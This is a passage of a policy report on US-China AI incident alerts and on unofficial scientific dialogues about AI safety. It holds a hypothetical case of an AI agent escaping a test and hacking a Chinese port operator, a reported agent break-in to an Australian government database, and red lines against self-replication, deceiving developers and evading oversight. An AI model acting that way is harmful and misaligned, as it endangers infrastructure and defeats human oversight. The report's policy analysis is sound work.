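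AI developers have a more obvious reason to advise Bessent, who needs to know what their models can do. He told CNBC in May that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been "very good partners" and that all their cooperation was voluntary. Singer recommends that officials work closely with developers to avoid accidentally revealing trade secrets or sensitive information, while keeping the companies' own interests in mind. Those interests could particularly affect the incident channel, since a developer would often prefer a high threshold for reporting its mistakes to a foreign government.

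China's foreign ministry relies heavily on outside scholars. Asia Society singles out the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its founding dean, Xue Lan, also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, and its honorary dean is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Both can explain the subject to diplomats, and Fu knows how the ministry works. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a report from another Tsinghua centre, refers to the presidents' agreement in May.

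But the foreign ministry did not lead the talks in New York. The scholars' advice may not reach He Lifeng, and it is unclear who advises him on AI. Asia Society suggested watching whether China would include Yi Zeng, an AI safety researcher who was China's nominee to the International AI Safety Report. Other Chinese scientists who understand frontier risks know their Western counterparts from unofficial dialogues. None of them can negotiate for China, but they could help officials work out what to ask for.

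### Who would send an alert?

Suppose an American developer discovers that an AI agent has escaped from a test and broken into the computers of a Chinese port operator. The developer shuts the agent down, but it may have left malicious software behind. Someone in Washington has to decide whether to warn Beijing.

| Step | Who might be responsible | What the governments have said publicly |
|---|---|---|
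| Tell the US government | The developer, perhaps through CAISSI or CISA | No reporting route for this channel |
| Find out what happened | CAISSI, CISA or the National Security Agency | No lead agency |
| Decide whether it is serious enough | Bessent, Clayton or the national cyber director | Bessent proposed national security events, without a published threshold |
| Approve and send the alert | One of the same officials, or the president | No named sender |
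| Receive it in Beijing | He Lifeng's office, the foreign ministry or the CAC | No named recipient |
| Respond | The port operator and several Chinese agencies | No published procedure |

Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what information each side would provide. EconoTimes also found that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

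The software could have spread to other ports by Monday, even if each delay had a reasonable explanation. The developer might want to be certain before reporting a crime it may have committed by accident. The National Security Agency might object to describing the attack in detail because that could reveal what it knows about Chinese networks. Bessent might worry about giving China a new grievance just before a round of trade talks.

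Past incidents suggest that delay is a serious concern. The Australian public did not learn about the OpenAI agent in a government database until three months after the break-in. Officials may have known earlier, but an alert system would have to work within hours.

The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 is a useful comparison. Their published memorandum specified the equipment and the cable route, and made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its own leader. The AI channel is harder to use, because officials must first recognise an incident inside a private company's systems. It also works only if the other government is willing to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

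The two governments may have settled some of these questions in private. They could keep the names of duty officers and the technical details secret without weakening the channel. But companies will probably notice many incidents first, and they need to know whom to tell.

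## Unofficial dialogues: scientists and nonprofits between governments

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Two years earlier, at a meeting in Venice, scientists from both countries had asked for international agreements on incident reporting. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial talks about extreme risks from AI, and nobody there had the power to negotiate such an agreement. The officials could have got the idea from the scientists, or from airlines and cybersecurity agencies, which have reported incidents to each other for decades.

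### Who runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convene the dialogues. Yao is a Turing Award winner and a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhang is a former president of the internet company Baidu and founded one of Tsinghua's AI institutes. They held the first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. CHAI's partners for the meeting were the nonprofit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation.

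The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, now organises the meetings. It started as a project of FAR AI in 2023 and had become independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Open Philanthropy, whose influence had worried critics before Bletchley, recommended grants totalling $1,167,513 to the forum. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $450,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and 2026.

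Nineteen people signed the Ditchley statement, four of them from Chinese institutions. By the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the number of signatories had risen to 32, about half of them based in China, going by the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Most signatories are academics, but some work for AI companies, including Anthropic, ByteDance and Zhipu. A few are officials, such as Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's media and technology regulator, who signed in Venice, so the dialogues are not purely Track 2.

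### What the five statements asked for

| Meeting | Main concern | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Compulsory registration of powerful models, independent audits, and immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | What AI systems must never do | Five red lines, and access to global markets only for countries whose rules meet common standards |
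| Venice, September 2024 | Enforcement and emergencies | An international body for national safety authorities, incident reporting, and research on verifying safety claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their developers | Safety assurances from developers, red lines that others can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors | Testing before release, delays for dangerous models, sharing of threat information, and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

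At Ditchley, the scientists asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least the same proportion. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice text, they asked for a "high-confidence safety case" for the most capable models, meaning a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design was safe. No developer could have produced one at the time, so the demand would have stopped the release of some models.

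The London statement is narrower and more urgent. Its full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, and focused on criminals and terrorists, whom both governments want to stop. They also wanted governments and developers to set thresholds for testing and delayed release through a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes how the participants drafted and signed it over three days.

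### How the scientists write a statement

Scientists at these meetings usually agree on a text first and then present it to officials or policy experts. On the first day of the two-day Beijing meeting, the participants discussed research and possible regulation, and agreed on the red lines. On the second, they presented the text to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), FAR AI's account of the meeting, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name them. In Venice, the scientists drafted their statement and then presented it to policy experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who signed it.

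It is unclear who drafts the text. The organisers probably prepare a version in advance, since two dozen people can agree on it in a day, but they have not published their drafts.

Fynn Heide, one of the organisers and now chief executive of the Safe AI Forum, helped write a guide to the general approach behind such meetings, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which came out on the same day as the Ditchley statement. The guide recommends that participants work on problems together instead of bargaining, and that nobody reveal afterwards who said what. If the whole group gets stuck, the organisers can hand the question to a smaller group. The guide also advises organisers to avoid the topic of military uses of AI, because it encourages people to think about winning, and to discourage participants from sharing technical details that could help a rival build a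 more powerful model.

The guide also recommends inviting people who want to solve the problem and can look beyond their governments' positions. This makes agreement more likely but less informative. Scientists who think the extreme risks are exaggerated have little reason to attend. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, includes some of them among its advisers and writers.

### The red lines and later official texts

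The five red lines are in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The table compares them, and some later requests, with what governments and other official bodies produced afterwards.

| What the scientists wrote | Later official text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing: no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Seoul ministers, May 2024: a model could pose a severe risk if it could replicate "without explicit human approval or permission" | A risk to watch for, not a ban |
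| Beijing: no substantial help with designing weapons of mass destruction | Seoul ministers: a severe risk if a model could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons | Leaves out states and nuclear weapons |
| Beijing: no consistent deception of designers or regulators about the other red lines | Seoul ministers: a severe risk if a model could evade human oversight, including by deception | A risk to watch for, not a ban |
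| Beijing: no autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses | EU code of practice, July 2025: companies must always assess the risk of cyberattacks | Assessment, not a ban |
| Beijing: no undue increase in an AI system's own power | Nothing similar in the Seoul ministers' statement | |
| Venice: countries should recognise each other's safety frameworks | China's action plan, July 2025: shared platforms for mutually recognised safety testing | Covers testing only |
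| London: a legal compact on testing and delayed release | American executive order, June 2026: companies may give the government access up to 30 days before wider release | Voluntary |

The match in the first row is the closest. The scientists published their sentence in March 2024, and the ministers used almost the same words ten weeks later. The head of Singapore's AI safety institute had signed the Beijing statement, and Singapore took part in Seoul. Bengio was then finishing his interim report for the summit. Either of them could have passed the wording on.

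But METR had been testing models for autonomous replication since 2023, when it was advising the British taskforce. British officials helped run the Seoul summit and could have described the same danger without reading the Beijing statement. China also did not sign the Seoul text, so the similarity is not evidence of agreement between the Chinese and western governments.

Officials raised some other ideas before the scientists did. The Ditchley scientists asked for a rapid way to shut down dangerous systems, but a Chinese diplomat had told the UN Security Council three months earlier that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" (quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026).

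The shared term "public good" can hide a disagreement. In Venice, the scientists called AI safety a public good to argue for sharing safety research across borders. The Chinese government's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI itself a public good, which supports China's case that other countries should not restrict access to the technology.

The Beijing meeting may have had more effect on companies than on governments. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the red lines, and two months later Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, joined the second day of discussions in Beijing, and his company signed the commitments later. These connections suggest that the meeting had some influence, though the British and South Korean hosts may have approached both companies anyway. By late 2025, neither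 company had published the safety framework it had promised.

### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation led by Brian Tse, connects the Chinese and western safety communities year-round. It explains Chinese policy to foreigners in an English-language newsletter and brings foreign scientists to China. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, it hosted a forum with Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and the heads of two large Chinese laboratories. Tse signed the Shanghai statement the following year.

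Besides arranging meetings, Concordia AI wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*, 2025). The framework sets red lines and "early warning indicators" for dangers such as cyberattacks, self-replication and deception, and the laboratory published tests of 18 models against them. Ten months earlier, the Venice scientists had asked for the same combination of red lines and early-warning thresholds in a statement that two of the laboratory's researchers signed.

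This is good evidence of a shared vocabulary, although the ideas may not have spread from west to east. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had already proposed yellow warning lines and red lines in July 2024, after the Beijing meeting but before Venice.

A go-between has an interest in presenting both sides as willing to cooperate, because its work depends on their willingness. Concordia AI is nonetheless fairly careful in its newsletter, where it noted that the 2025 action plan named no government body to carry it out and that Premier Li Qiang's remarks on safety had hardly changed in a year.

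### Who belongs to China's safety association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, but it is a network of existing institutions, not a government agency. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the most detailed account. CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

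Singer and his co-authors found that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions. Its network structure meant the government did not have to choose a single institution. It also let China join talks on frontier risks without imposing new rules on its own developers.

The association's relationship with the government is now a little clearer. According to Concordia AI, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre under China's state planning commission, said in July 2025 that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". Tsinghua AIIG, the university's AI governance institute, describes it as "representing China" in exchanges with foreign institutes. Neither description shows who gives the association instructions, and it did not lead the 2026 talks with the United States.

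Three of its leading figures, Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan, have also signed IDAIS statements. They speak for themselves at some meetings but may speak for China at others. A Western scientist who hears a proposal from Xue over dinner has to guess whether it is Xue's own idea or one that a ministry wants to gauge reactions to.

### Brookings, Tsinghua and the meetings in Singapore

Think-tank dialogues are smaller and less public. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run one on AI and security since 2019. John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying led the early rounds. The participants are mostly foreign policy and defence specialists, and they discuss military AI, the subject that Guest and colleagues advise scientists to avoid.

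The two institutions have also worked on a glossary of AI terms, which is useful because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Two delegations can agree to promote *anquan* while one is thinking about accidents and the other about foreign attacks. A shared definition would have helped the officials who later had to decide what counts as an AI incident.

In Lima, Biden and Xi reached an understanding that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This fits the subject of the Brookings dialogue, but there is no public record of either leader's staff crediting the dialogue, and the American government had already adopted that policy for its own weapons in 2022.

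Singapore's government offers a Track 1.5 format. In 2025 it gathered more than 100 experts from 11 countries to agree on priorities for safety research, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, published by the OECD's AI policy observatory. Contributors to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include Kim Myuhng Joo, the head of South Korea's institute, Hu Naying of a Chinese state research academy, and staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They took part in a personal capacity. Hu had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, and another contributor, Ong Chen Hui, had signed the one in Venice.

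Officials who attend such a meeting hear the arguments directly, but they are also likely to be more cautious. Research priorities suit this format because a government can endorse a study of how to monitor AI agents without accepting a limit on them. The IDAIS scientists are freer to ask for bans, but no official has to act on their requests.

### Do the ideas reach negotiators?

An idea from a dialogue can influence an agreement only if someone with authority hears it and accepts it, and a negotiator then includes it in a draft.

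There is good evidence that participants reach senior people in China. They have met officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Just before the 2025 World AI Conference, Geoffrey Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology during the conference. Concordia AI notes that the official accounts of these meetings do not specify which risks they discussed.

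The organisers describe no comparable meeting with senior American officials, though individual participants may have briefed Washington on their own. The gap is serious because the American government has been the most hostile to the binding international rules that the scientists want.

Matt Clifford's "track 2 work" before the Bletchley summit shows that a negotiator with the British prime minister's backing thought unofficial contacts were worth his time. He did not say whom he met or whether the work changed the declaration. The Ditchley scientists met a few weeks before the summit, and Bengio was already on the British taskforce's advisory board, but the scientists published their statement only the day before governments adopted the declaration. The declaration does not include their main request, compulsory registration of powerful models.

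Zhang Ya-Qin, who convenes the dialogues, has made the boldest claim. He said in 2024 that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for their policies, as quoted in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). He did not name a policy, so the claim is hard to check.

Supporters of these dialogues can point to a change in what Chinese leaders say. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists published by Stanford University, reported that Xi Jinping publicly mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in July 2026, apparently for the first time. One contributor doubted that Xi meant this in the sense safety researchers do. The day before, an essay in the party's main theory journal had used human control in a broader sense that included preserving human judgement.

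Xi could also have heard the warning from Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned publicly that July that self-improving systems could escape human control. Zheng does not appear among the signatories of the first four IDAIS statements.

Singer and his co-authors argue that ideas about AI safety spread into China through people like Yao and Fu, who then built an institution around those ideas. Their account draws on dozens of interviews and is persuasive about the association's origins. One co-author, Oliver Guest, was also the lead author of the guide with Heide, so he is sympathetic to such dialogues. Even so, he and his co-authors think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions.

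The influence of outside experts is harder to trace in the incident channel of 2026. In July 2025, 14 months before Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed his alerts, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres held a private workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination. Experts in both countries had already worked on the problem, and some of them advise officials. But nobody has shown that their work reached Bessent or He Lifeng, and the lack of published thresholds suggests that the governments did not simply adopt a finished plan.

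### What Pugwash achieved

The dialogues' supporters often compare them to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with helping bring about several arms control treaties. The Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, co-hosted the Venice meeting.

Historians can document some of the steps by which an idea from an unofficial meeting reached a head of government in 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union were stuck on how to check a ban on nuclear tests, because the Soviet government regarded foreign inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash conference in London that September, Soviet and American scientists suggested sealed automatic stations that would detect underground explosions. In December, Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three of them in a letter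 to John F. Kennedy.

The treaty did not include the idea. The two governments still disagreed about the number of inspections, and in 1963 they banned tests everywhere except underground, which made the stations unnecessary.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a better example of persuasion. For years, at Pugwash and in a smaller study group, American scientists had told Soviet colleagues that missile defences would only encourage the other side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument when American leaders made it in 1967, but five years later his government signed a treaty based on it. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista used interviews and Soviet documents to trace how the scientists' arguments reached officials.

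Historians cannot show that the treaty would have failed without them. Missile defences were expensive and did not work well, and the American government was making the same case through official channels. Soviet leaders also had a new reason to negotiate once the United States began building its own system.

Pugwash also had failures relevant to AI. Guest and colleagues, drawing on historians of the conferences, note that it lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman Americans considered too friendly to communism. Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance for fear of political attacks. Some people criticized the conferences as too communist, and others as too anti-communist.

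Pugwash began six years before the test ban and fifteen years before the missile treaty, so the AI dialogues, which are only three years old, may still have time to influence agreements. However, their participants may find it harder to get the knowledge they need. Several Pugwash scientists had built nuclear weapons or advised the governments that owned them, whereas in AI, companies know the most about the newest models and can change them between meetings.

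### Objections and the organisers' replies

Chinese participants' ties to their government make them useful as messengers, but critics may doubt their independence. BAAI, which co-hosted the Beijing dialogue, receives money from China's central government and the city of Beijing. Guest and colleagues accept that Chinese participants will on average have closer ties to their government than Americans do, and that this may limit what they can say. They argue that people in Track 2 talks can have such ties as long as they speak for themselves, and that the Soviet scientists at Pugwash were in a similar position.

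There is some evidence that the statements do more than repeat official positions. China encourages open-source AI, and its companies lead in open models. Yet Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the London statement, which says that releasing such models is irreversible and supports delaying release when a model has dangerous cyber capabilities.

The western participants have the opposite problem, since they represent nobody. The organisers do not dispute this, and they advise facilitators to make clear that everyone speaks only for themselves, partly so that governments do not accuse them of conducting their own foreign policy. Speaking only for oneself is fine when a scientist is testing an idea, but less satisfying when the signatories propose that countries lose access to global markets if their rules fall short. The published lists for the first four dialogues include nobody from an institution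 in Africa, Latin America or India, although such a rule would affect those places too.

The organisers take the objection about secrecy most seriously. Guest and colleagues concede that confidentiality "may reduce accountability in significant and harmful ways", but think it is worthwhile for Track 2 talks because people speak more freely. The dialogues publish their statements and the names of the signatories, which is more than most think-tank dialogues do, but not the names of the officials who hear the proposals.

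The 1975 meeting of biologists at Asilomar, California, on the dangers of genetic engineering is a precedent for more openness. The main organiser, Paul Berg, let journalists attend, which he thought protected the scientists from the charge that they had settled the rules in secret. Letting journalists in might be too risky for a Chinese participant today, but the Safe AI Forum could at least name the government departments it meets.

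Some of the scepticism comes from people close to the dialogues. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), a researcher at the Tsinghua centre that works with Brookings complains that experts identify the same shared risks at "conference after conference", and sees a "profound paradox" behind the apparent consensus. The IDAIS statements are open to this criticism, since the signatories have asked for independent audits and red lines several times without getting a binding international agreement on either.

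The London signatories made a checkable prediction that by April 2027 non-state actors with very few resources would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have.
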